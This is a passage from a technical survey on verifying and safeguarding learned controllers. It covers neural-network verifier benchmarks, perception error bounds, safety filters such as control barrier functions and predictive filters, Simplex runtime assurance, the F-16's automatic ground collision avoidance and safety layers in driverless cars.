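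When a search finds no counterexample, the strength of that evidence also depends on how good the search is. One benchmark in the competition contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while PyRAT, the verifier that came third overall, found seven.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 of these and another had 94, while α,β-CROWN had one. A false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. On a benchmark of image-recognition networks, for instance, a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, and α,β-CROWN for proving 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers,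 so the scores can't show whether ACT's lead is real.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a property proved by only a tiny margin can fail in the deployed network. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

Even a correct proof applies only to the plant model. When the proof includes model error in the disturbance, Wei and colleagues write that the guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself".

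### Perception without a formula for correctness

To verify a controller, an engineer specifies a box of states, such as every offset from 20 to 50 cm. Nobody can similarly specify every image that shows a lane centre 30 cm to the left, because those images include wet roads, low sun, worn paint and scenes that no camera has recorded yet. A verifier therefore cannot check that a perception model is correct on every image.

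A verifier can check small changes to a particular image. One competition benchmark asks whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns slightly, for example by up to 0.01 mm in either direction. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the network does in 93 of 100 problems. A proof for that example covers 0.02 mm of movement, so an engineer would need about 50,000 proofs to cover one metre along a single line, for one object in one room.

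It is more practical to limit the perception error and prove that the loop is safe for every error within the limit. Suppose a network estimates the steering car's offset with an error v of at most ε, and the controller removes half of the estimated offset at each step. With gusts w of up to 0.1 m, the offset x follows

x′ = x − 0.5(x + v) + w = 0.5x − 0.5v + w.

The errors and gusts add at most 0.5ε + 0.1 per step, while the controller halves what was there before. A car that starts near the centre therefore never strays further than

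(0.5ε + 0.1)/(1 − 0.5) = ε + 0.2 metres.

The car has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it stays in its lane if the perception error never exceeds 0.65 m. This requirement can be stated without referring to pixels, and it is much weaker than requiring the network to be correct on every image. It allows any sequence of errors within that limit, including those of a network that always places the car 60 cm too far to the left. For a neural controller, the verifier can treat the perception error v as an extra input and check every combination of state and error. The tutorial by Li and colleagues handles outside disturbances in this way.

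### Aircraft taxiing with generated images

To prove something about the perception error itself, researchers can model the camera. In one competition benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The camera is replaced by a generative network trained to produce similar images. The network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The generative network and the controller together form a single network with four inputs instead of one for every pixel.

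The benchmark divides these inputs into regions, and verifiers must determine whether the steering output in each region stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. Where such a proof exists, an engineer can replace the camera, the perception and the controller with the linear formula and a bounded error, and then analyse the closed loop. The benchmark doesn't include this closed-loop analysis.

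In another benchmark, one network generates an image for a given distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove or disprove that the estimate stays in a range slightly wider than that of the true distances. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. These results show that a verifier can refute a proposed error limit as well as confirm one, but they don't measure how often perception fails on a road, because the designers chose the ranges.

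### The objection that the bound rests on sampled images

Both ways of handling perception depend on collected images. An engineer who measures the offset error on 30,000 independent images and finds none above 0.65 m can claim, with 95% confidence, that at most one image in 10,000 exceeds the limit. At ten images a second, that still allows one such error every 17 minutes, and consecutive images from a drive are far from independent. A generative network has the same problem because it also learns from sampled images. A proof about all of its possible outputs doesn't cover a puddle or an oil stain that the network can't generate.

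This objection is right that the closed-loop proof can't be more certain than its error limit. The proof is still useful because it replaces a vague demand for good vision with a number that engineers can test and a second sensor can check while the car drives. It also shows how much error the loop can tolerate. If the measured errors stay below 10 cm, an engineer has far more reason to trust a limit of 65 cm than one of 11 cm, although the measurements alone don't prove either.

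An error limit suits tasks such as estimating an offset, where the error can be measured in centimetres. It suits detection less well, because a detector that misses a pedestrian or a construction zone gives no estimate to compare with the truth. A proof for the braking car could instead assume that the network detects every stationary obstacle while the obstacle is still at least 33.3 m away. The proof would still hold if the network missed an obstacle at 60 m, but the evidence that it never misses one at 33.3 m would again come from obstacles already photographed or simulated.

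## How a safety filter constrains a learned controller

Proving a Lyapunov condition for a small network can take hours when the plant has eight state variables, and driving policies use far larger networks. Engineers can avoid having to verify such a policy by putting a smaller module, called a safety filter, between it and the plant. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and passes it on if the plant can still stay safe afterward. Otherwise, it substitutes another action. The proof then has to cover only the filter and the plant.

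*Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2017) defines this arrangement using a safe set and a safe control law. Inside the set, the learned policy controls the plant. The safe control law takes over when the state reaches the edge of the set or the policy proposes an action the actuators can't perform. The set must be invariant whatever the policy proposes. Unlike a record of road miles, a proof of this invariance remains valid after any software update that doesn't change the filter or its inputs.

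### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds every state from which the plant can stay safe. Let l(x) be a safety margin that is negative once the plant has failed, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value V(x) is the lowest margin the plant will ever have, starting from x, if the controller does its best to keep the margin high. From a state with a negative V, no controller can prevent a failure. V satisfies

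V(x) = min{l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u))},

because the lowest margin occurs either now or after the best available action. A program lays a grid over the state space, sets V equal to l at each point, and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. To allow for disturbances, it assumes the worst permitted disturbance after each action.

The braking car doesn't need a grid. Its best action is full braking, which gives at least 6 m/s², and the distance left when it stops is

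V = d − v²/12.

This is the margin that defined the car's invariant set. At 20 m/s and 34 m from the obstacle, it is 34 − 33.33 = 0.67 m.

Most plants have no such formula, so a program has to compute V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, it needs 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six variables. A quadrotor moving in three dimensions has twelve. Once V is computed, the filter only has to look up its value at the state the proposed action would lead to.

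### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The set where a control barrier function b is positive need not be the largest safe set, so an engineer can sometimes write b by hand. Schoellig and colleagues give the filter as an optimisation problem that the computer solves at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)).

Here u_des is the action the learned policy proposes. The function α increases from zero and never exceeds its argument. A common choice is α(b) = ηb with η between 0 and 1, which requires the next margin to be at least (1 − η) times the current one. A margin that starts positive therefore can't become negative.

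Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s, its distance from the obstacle is d = 34 m, and its safety margin is b = d − v²/12. The learned policy estimates a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 25 m, so it proposes to coast for the next 0.1 s. The car would travel 2 m without slowing down, and its margin would fall to 32 − 33.33 = −1.33 m. If the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the car would then hit the obstacle at 4 m/s even under full braking. If the car instead brakes fully at 6 m/s² for that 0.1 s, it slows to 19.4 m/s at 32.03 m from the obstacle, and the margin is still 0.67 m. The filter must therefore override the policy.

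The vehicle doesn't have to brake fully yet. With η = 1, the margin may fall to zero in one step, so the vehicle must slow by at least 4.0 m/s². With η = 0.1, the margin must stay above 0.6 m, which requires at least 5.8 m/s². A smaller η also makes the filter intervene earlier. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces the margin by 2 m per step, so the filter first acts 35.3 m from the obstacle with η = 1 and 53.3 m away with η = 0.1.

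In continuous time, the condition is often linear in the action, and the filter becomes a quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly. The car's margin changes at the rate −v + va/6. Requiring this rate to be at least −cb gives

a ≥ 6(1 − cb/v),

which is again 5.8 m/s² for c = 1 per second.

The difficult part is finding b, which must leave the controller at least one permitted action in every safe state. The distance d alone would not work, because it can still be positive when the car can no longer stop in time. Valid functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear plants.

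### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive filter plans at every step, so it doesn't need a large safe set computed in advance. It searches for a plan of T actions that satisfies all constraints and ends in a small terminal set, where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe indefinitely. It chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposes, applies that action, and plans again. If the model is exact and a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, because the filter can reuse the rest of the previous plan and add a final action from the simple controller. Constraint tightening extends this argument to models with bounded error.

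For the braking car, the terminal set is all permitted states in which the car is stationary. No plan that starts with coasting reaches this set in time, so the filter brakes at 4.0 m/s², like the barrier filter with η = 1. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 34 steps of 0.1 s. A filter that plans only 20 steps ahead can plan a speed reduction of at most 12 m/s, so it would find no plan from 20 m/s even on an empty road. The designer has to lengthen the plan or find a larger terminal set.

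Shielding, a method from reinforcement learning, replaces the search with a yes-or-no check. In one version, a program simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, such as full braking. If the simulated run ends safely, the action goes through. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. For the car, this shield would brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

| Design | Computed in advance | Computed at each step | Where it becomes too costly |
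|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | V at every point of a grid | One lookup | More than about six state variables |
| Control barrier function | The function b | A small optimisation over one action | Finding b for a nonlinear plant |
| Predictive filter | A small terminal set and its controller | An optimisation over a whole plan | Long plans for a nonlinear plant |

A predictive filter can use most of the computing time available between commands. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, built one for a simulated self-parking car that needs a command every 100 ms. Their filter took about 80 ms to plan 20 steps ahead on a desktop computer. A rival design, which solved a separate problem for each of four candidate manoeuvres, took 237 to 351 ms on average.

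### Filters compared with penalties

Developers can also train a policy to avoid violations by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each one. In a Lagrangian method, the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training until violations stay within a set limit. Both methods lower the expected number of violations, but neither guarantees anything about a particular run, whereas a filter applies its condition at every step of every run.

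Kushwaha and Biron compared these approaches in simulation, training five policies per method and testing each for 50 episodes. Their filter used a barrier function and a learned model of the plant.

| Task and measure | Unprotected | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: episodes breaking a limit the filter covers | 58% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Pole on a cart: return | 141 | 136 | 137 | 136 |
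| 3D quadrotor: episodes breaking a limit the filter covers | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3D quadrotor: steps breaking any limit | 12.2% | 0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 3D quadrotor: return | 212 | 192 | 204 | 213 |
| Walker: steps above the speed limit | 88% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Walker: return | 4,347 | 2,697 | 2,835 | 2,540 |
| HalfCheetah: steps above the speed limit | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah: return | 10,194 | 2,751 | 2,681 | 2,710 |

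The filter did best on the pole, where it removed every violation and reduced the return by about 4%. On the quadrotor, it enforced only the minimum altitude, so the policy kept breaking limits on speed and angle, while the penalised policies had learned to stay within all the limits. On HalfCheetah, the return fell by 73%, but the penalised policies lost just as much, because the task rewards running fast and the limit forbids it. On Walker, the fixed penalty was safer and gave a higher return than the filter, whose model described the robot's contact with the ground poorly.

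Developers can combine the methods. A penalty can cover the constraints that lack a barrier function, and a filter can be added after training. Kushwaha and Biron added their filter to 120 policies trained without it, and the number that passed their closed-loop safety test rose from 78 to 114. A filter can also make training safer. A planar quadrotor had 5.7 violations per thousand training steps with the filter, 13.8 with the fixed penalty and 24.5 with the Lagrangian method.

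### What caution costs

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter doesn't limit how well a safe policy can perform, although many researchers believe that filters do. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the plant out of the largest safe set. The best safe policy never proposes such an action, so the filter leaves it unchanged and it remains available to the learning algorithm. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter has corrected it, so it can't perform better than the best safe policy. If an algorithm finds the best policy with the filter in place, the filtered policy therefore performs as well as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place during use.

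The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that training converges. Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks, and the filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered ones. On one task, the car learned faster with a filter because it spent less time on unsafe attempts. But in 4 of Kushwaha and Biron's 10 runs with the pole, learning stopped because the filter turned so many different proposals into the same action that the algorithm couldn't distinguish good proposals from bad. A small penalty on the filter's corrections fixed all four runs. *Turning Safety into Competence*, a 2026 paper on competitive robot games, likewise trains each policy with the filter it will use later, so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

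Real filters are often too cautious because they treat model error as if it could push the state in any direction. Wabersich and Zeilinger illustrate this with the plant dx/dt = x − x³ + u, where x and u must both stay between −2 and 2. The engineer doesn't know the term −x³ and has only measurements of it, which reach 8 in size. An engineer who treats the term as an arbitrary disturbance of that size finds no safe set, because an actuator limited to 2 can't resist it. But the measured term is −8 at x = 2 and 8 at x = −2, so it pushes the state inward, and the whole permitted range is safe even with the actuator switched off.

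A filter can also be too cautious by assuming that a disturbance lasts longer than it can. Suppose the car's brakes normally give 6 m/s² but can fall 2 m/s² short. A filter that allows for the shortfall throughout the stop needs 50 m from 20 m/s. If the shortfall never lasts more than a second in total, it reduces the speed lost to braking by at most 2 m/s. The car then needs no more distance than it would to stop from 22 m/s with full braking, which is 22²/(2 × 6) = 40.3 m. Yu and Fan (2026) build a filter on this idea in *LEAP-CBF*. For each state, a network estimates the smallest total disturbance that could make the plant fail under a fallback policy, and the filter intervenes when this estimate drops to a chosen budget. They simulated a robot crossing a crowd whose members could suddenly turn towards it. With filters that assumed a limit on the disturbance at each moment, the robot either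 collided too often or made too little progress, depending on the limit. The new filter gave a better balance. The proofs apply to the exact value of the smallest total disturbance, but not to the network's estimate of it.

A filter that only corrects actions can leave a machine stuck. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a drone commanded to fly forward along a cluttered hallway. The filter steered it around and over obstacles until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. In Jun and Joa's parking simulation, no filtered car collided. But when a wall blocked the policy's preferred route, a standard filter that stays close to one planned trajectory stopped the car short of its goal in all 50 scenarios. Their filter considers all of the policy's candidate manoeuvres at once. When it planned 20 steps ahead, the car reached a parking place in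 all 50 scenarios, but the return was 31% below that of the unfiltered policy on an empty site, partly because of the obstacles themselves.

### When no action satisfies the filter

If the car is 34 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the road turns out to be icy, no action will keep it safe. A filter can also fail to find a safe action because two constraints conflict or because the optimisation misses a solution that exists. Jun and Joa's filter has no terminal set, so finding a plan at one step doesn't guarantee that it will find one at the next.

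The filter still has to send a command when the optimisation has no solution. In that case, So and colleagues switch to the fallback policy. Kushwaha and Biron let the filter violate its condition but penalise violations heavily, so it chooses the smallest violation the actuators allow. If the plant is already outside the safe set, they require only that the margin doesn't get worse. These measures are sensible, but the proof of safety doesn't cover the steps on which the filter uses them.

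Designers can check for this problem before training. Kushwaha and Biron divide the largest change the actuators can make to the barrier function in one step by the margin reserved for model error, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. In their two navigation tasks, the filter worked where the ratio was 1.38 and failed where it was 0.91.

### Wrong models and uncertain states

A filter predicts the next state from a model and a measurement, and both can be wrong. If the obstacle is 1 m closer than the car's sensors report, a margin of 0.67 m is really −0.33 m. An engineer who can bound these errors can build the bounds into the filter. With a distance error of at most 1 m and a speed error of at most 0.5 m/s, a car that measures its speed as 20 m/s needs a distance of 20.5²/12 + 1 = 36.0 m instead of 33.3 m. This is harder for more complicated plants. According to *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback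 Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022), predictive filters typically need the full state and don't handle partial measurements.

Timing errors can also make a safety filter fail. When Kushwaha and Biron delayed each action by one step, the filtered pole broke its limits in at least 93% of episodes, about as often as the unfiltered one. Small errors can be harmless if the barrier is stricter than the real requirement. The drone in the hallway went slightly outside its barrier's safe set several times without breaking any of the original constraints.

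When nobody has a reliable bound on the model error, a filter can adjust its margin based on the errors it observes. Kushwaha and Biron did this while training their walking and running robots. When an error exceeded the margin, the filter raised the margin by 0.95 of a fixed amount; otherwise, it lowered the margin by 0.05 of that amount. The margin therefore settles where about one error in 20 exceeds it. With the adjustable margin, Walker exceeded the speed limit on 2.4% of steps and HalfCheetah on 0%, compared with 32% and 72% with a fixed margin.

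### Filters that are themselves learned

A grid can't cover a plant with dozens of state variables, so developers increasingly train a network to approximate V and a backup policy to keep V high. The network satisfies the equation for V only approximately, so a positive value no longer proves that a state is safe. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a filter that used the learned V reduced violations but didn't eliminate them.

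A second version of the filter kept the learned backup policy but checked it by simulating each proposed action followed by the backup policy. The filter accepted the action only if the simulated car came to rest without touching anything. This version had no violations. The backup policy doesn't need to be reliable, because a bad one only makes the filter refuse more actions. The guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the simulation, which was easier to achieve in these experiments because the car itself was simulated.

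When a filter relies on camera images, developers have no exact simulation to check against. They use a world model, which, like the networks of Nath and colleagues, compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. The filter learns V and the backup policy from these predictions. Developers have begun to try such filters on real machines. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid avoiding obstacles with a filter that senses them only through a camera.

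Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold at which the backup policy takes over. Their filter, ACoFi, predicts a safety value for each action and recalculates it after the next image. It keeps a list of the shortfalls and raises the threshold by an amount that should cover most of them. Let αₜ be the share of shortfalls it leaves uncovered at step t. The rule is

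αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the latest shortfall exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss. This works without any assumption about how the errors arise. If αₜ starts at the target, at most 21.7% of the first 1,000 steps can be misses. But all of those misses could happen near obstacles, and Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee.

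One test of ACoFi used a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals. Without a filter, the policy spent 287 of every 1,000 steps in states that the learned V rated unsafe, and reached 5.9 goals. A fixed threshold reduced these figures to 140 steps and 1.2 goals. ACoFi reduced the unsafe steps to between 20 and 54, depending on α, and reached about one goal. The filter was therefore too cautious to be very useful on this task. The unsafe-step counts also came from the same network that the filter used to make its decisions.

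*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how such a score can mislead. In a simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it move 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. ACoFi's shortfall stayed at zero for several steps because the predicted and recalculated values came from the same inaccurate network, and the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe, a filter that checks for disagreement among several networks, also missed the change because the networks agreed on the wrong prediction.

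Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the list of numbers the world model predicted and the list it computes from the next image. Recent distances set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V in that region. They tested the filter in 480 runs, with a robot arm replaying recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing attempts as the best competing filter.

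Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the robot arm, the limit is 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with 75% probability. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts intervening. They acknowledge that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

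A camera-based filter can also fail because the world model discards information that matters for safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a block that only the camera could detect. They set each camera-based filter to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions, using conformal prediction. The table gives goals reached as a share of episodes where the goal was reachable, and contacts as a share of all episodes.

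| Filter | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Knows the block's true position | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Uses the planner's world model | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Uses a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Uses a separate network trained only on safety labels | 72% | 6% | 1% |

Mootz and colleagues then created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the planner's world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It still met its overall 2% limit because walls caused most of the hazards and it refused 30% of safe actions, but it accepted 15% of the actions that the block made hazardous. The separate network reduced the share of safe actions refused to 16% and the share of block-related hazardous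 actions accepted to 3%.

The 2% limit applies to each hazardous proposal separately, so it doesn't bound the risk of a whole run. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated it on random actions, and they leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work.

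## Safety layers in real control architectures

Researchers have tested most safety filters for learned policies only in simulation or on small robots. Safety layers have a longer record in aircraft, where the controller they override is usually a person. Nobody can verify a pilot's decisions or a large neural network's in advance, so these aircraft are a useful test of the claim that the architecture should enforce safety.

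### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance lets a trusted part of a system take control from an untrusted part while the machine operates. The Simplex architecture does this with two complete controllers and a switch. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the primary controller does the machine's normal work and can be a pilot, a neural network or anything else. The backup controller continuously computes an action that would keep the machine safe. A monitor watches for an imminent violation of a safety limit, and decision logic sends one of the two actions to the machine.

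Let S be a set of permitted states that the backup controller keeps invariant. At each step, the monitor predicts the state f(x, u_des) that the primary controller's proposed action would lead to. The switching rule is:

- if f(x, u_des) is in S, apply u_des;
- otherwise, apply the backup controller's action.

If the plant is in S now, it will still be in S after the next step, because either the monitor has checked that the primary controller's action keeps it there or the backup controller is acting. The backup controller's actions never take the plant out of S. The same is true at every later step, however the primary controller chooses its actions.

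For many plants, S is too complicated to compute in advance, so the monitor simulates the backup controller instead, as in shielding. If the backup controller fails to find a new safe route, Hobbs and colleagues let the machine follow the last route the monitor approved. The simulation's errors tend to grow with the length of the route.

### The last recoverable moment

A backup controller is useful only while it can still recover the plant, so the monitor often has to switch before anything has visibly gone wrong. The monitor also has to allow for delays. If half a second can pass between the last check that the primary controller passes and the moment the car's brakes take hold, the proof has to cover full throttle during that time, because nothing guarantees that an untrusted controller will coast.

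If the delay is τ and the car can accelerate at up to b, the monitor may leave the primary controller in charge only if

d ≥ vτ + bτ²/2 + (v + bτ)²/12.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the delay, and the last is its stopping distance at 6 m/s² from the higher speed. With v = 20 m/s, b = 3 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the monitor must switch 48.9 m from the obstacle, compared with 33.3 m without the delay. Of the extra 15.6 m, 10 m would be needed even if the car coasted, and the other 5.6 m is needed because the controller might accelerate during the delay. If the monitor waited until 33.3 m were left, the car could hit the obstacle at 13.7 m/s.

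### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and the US Air Force has used it on F-16s since late 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path enters a buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g until the aircraft is clear.

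A simplified dive shows how little time there is. Suppose an F-16 dives at 60° and a constant speed V of 200 m/s. During a 5g pull with level wings, its path turns upward at a rate of (5 − cos γ)g/V, where γ is the dive angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Meanwhile, the aircraft loses height at a rate of V sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating from 60° to level flight gives a height loss of

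(V²/g) × ln((5 − cos 60°)/(5 − 1)) ≈ 480 m.

If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 173 m, so the recovery must begin at least 653 m above the ground.

The automatic recovery mustn't begin much earlier either, because pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the pilots' ratings that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 60° dive, the system therefore has a band of about 260 m in which it can start a recovery without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground.

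The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions depends on pilots leaving the system on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make them turn it off. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or switch the system off.

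In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover, and Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In an earlier incident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot the system saved was conscious and helped by pulling 7g, and the aircraft recovered at 1,680 feet. The system alone would have recovered it roughly 1,300 feet lower.

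Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits its ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026, when he announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. For comparison, *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 crashes of US Air Force F-16s into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The US Navy now plans to install the system on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week.

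The saves made by the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system are good evidence that a simple trusted layer can rescue a machine from a controller that nobody can verify. They are weaker evidence about how often the layer fails, because a count of saves leaves out the misses. Even if the system had never missed, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would show only that its failure rate is below about 22%, with 95% confidence. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

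The untrusted controller in these aircraft is a trained pilot, who rarely needs rescuing. More than 600 F-16s have carried the system, and it has made about one save a year. A learned policy might need its backup far more often.

### Aviation standards for learned components

The American standards organisation ASTM publishes F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind, and they describe the Simplex architecture as a near-term route to certification. The developer concentrates verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup, because the primary controller can't meet existing standards. The first edition of F3269 followed the Simplex design, and the second also allows for filters that adjust an action instead of replacing it.

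The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started by proposing requirements for AI itself. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among its subjects. The proposal covers only AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), so it can't be used to approve an aircraft that flies without human oversight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

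A system with a safety layer still needs a good primary controller, as Hobbs and colleagues state. Suppose the system must meet the aviation target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. If the primary controller needs intervention once every 100 hours, the safety layer may fail in at most one intervention out of 10 million. A better primary controller that needs intervention only once every 100,000 hours raises that limit to one in 10,000.

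Engineers could test the second pair of figures with far less than three billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, 100 aircraft flying continuously for 125 days without needing a rescue would support the primary controller's figure, and 30,000 successful test rescues would support the layer's. A safety layer can therefore replace an untestable claim with two testable ones, which may be the best practical argument for using one. But engineers can multiply the two rates only if the test rescues are as hard as the real ones, and a situation that causes the primary controller to fail may also cause the layer to fail.

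### Safety layers in driverless cars

In its August 2026 account of how it builds AI, Waymo argues against letting a single network turn camera images directly into steering commands, because the network's decisions would be hard to understand. Waymo's cars therefore carry a separate layer that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer serves as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

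Some checks in a safety layer are simple enough to prove correct. A car that follows a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 20 m/s on a 50 m bend, that is 8 m/s². If the tyres can supply only 6 m/s², the safety layer can reject the path with one line of arithmetic. Checking for collisions and traffic violations also requires information about what is around the car and what other road users will do next.

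Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques, so the layer isn't a trusted monitor in the Simplex sense unless someone can bound its errors. Waymo has published no proof that the layer catches unsafe paths. In its account, Waymo doesn't state how often the layer misses an unsafe path or what the car does after the layer rejects one. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026, after the account appeared, and the layer didn't prevent these incidents if it was running on those cars.

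The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a broader idea of a safety architecture in *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026), which presents Halos, a safety system for driverless cars. Halos spans three computing platforms: one for training the AI, one for simulating driving, and one that runs in the car. Training and simulation can remove faults before a car reaches the road, but they can't override a bad action once it is there. The Simplex argument applies only to a component that runs in the car and can override the driving software. Waymo describes such a component, whereas NVIDIA's summary of Halos covers safety throughout development and use.

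### Limiters in 62 Simulink controllers

Engineers often design controllers in Simulink by connecting blocks in a diagram. One common block, Saturation, keeps commands between set upper and lower limits. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined 62 models from open sources, half traditional and half AI-enabled. They found blocks from the category that includes limiters in 32.3% of the traditional models and 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones. They conclude that developers of AI controllers have moved constraints out of the diagram and into training, for example as reward penalties, where a reviewer can't see them.

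The table, calculated from the study's percentages, shows that this difference depends heavily on which controllers were in the sample.

| Controller | Group | Models | Models with a block from the limiter category |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID (reacts to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change) | Traditional | 11 | 8 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | Traditional | 4 | 1 |
| State-based | Traditional | 3 | 1 |
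| Conditional logic | Traditional | 7 | 0 |
| Model predictive | Traditional | 6 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | AI-enabled | 23 | 0 |
| Other neural network | AI-enabled | 3 | 2 |
| Fuzzy logic | AI-enabled | 5 | 2 |

The 23 reinforcement-learning models all use the same template, so they are closer to one design than to 23. Half of the other eight AI-enabled models have such a block, a larger share than among the traditional models. The model predictive controllers also have none, but controllers of this type normally enforce limits inside their optimisation and don't need a separate block. Developers can also write a limit into a block of custom code, which the study counts in another category, so a model without a separate limit block may still have a limit. Custom blocks appear in 93.5% of the AI-enabled models and 45.2% of the traditional ones.

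The category is broad because it also includes blocks that model friction or slack in gears. A limiter protects much less than a safety filter does. It keeps a brake command between zero and full braking, but it would let the car coast into an obstacle, because zero braking is within the permitted range.

A better reason for concern is that the 13 practitioners surveyed in the study rated this category as more essential in AI-enabled models (3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5) than in traditional ones (2.5), although fewer AI-enabled models contain it. Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that the practitioners mistook other signal-processing blocks for constraints. If so, a safety reviewer reading a diagram could also think it shows a protection that isn't there. The sample is small, but developers could easily prevent this confusion by putting each safety limit in a separate, labelled component.

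### Shared sensors

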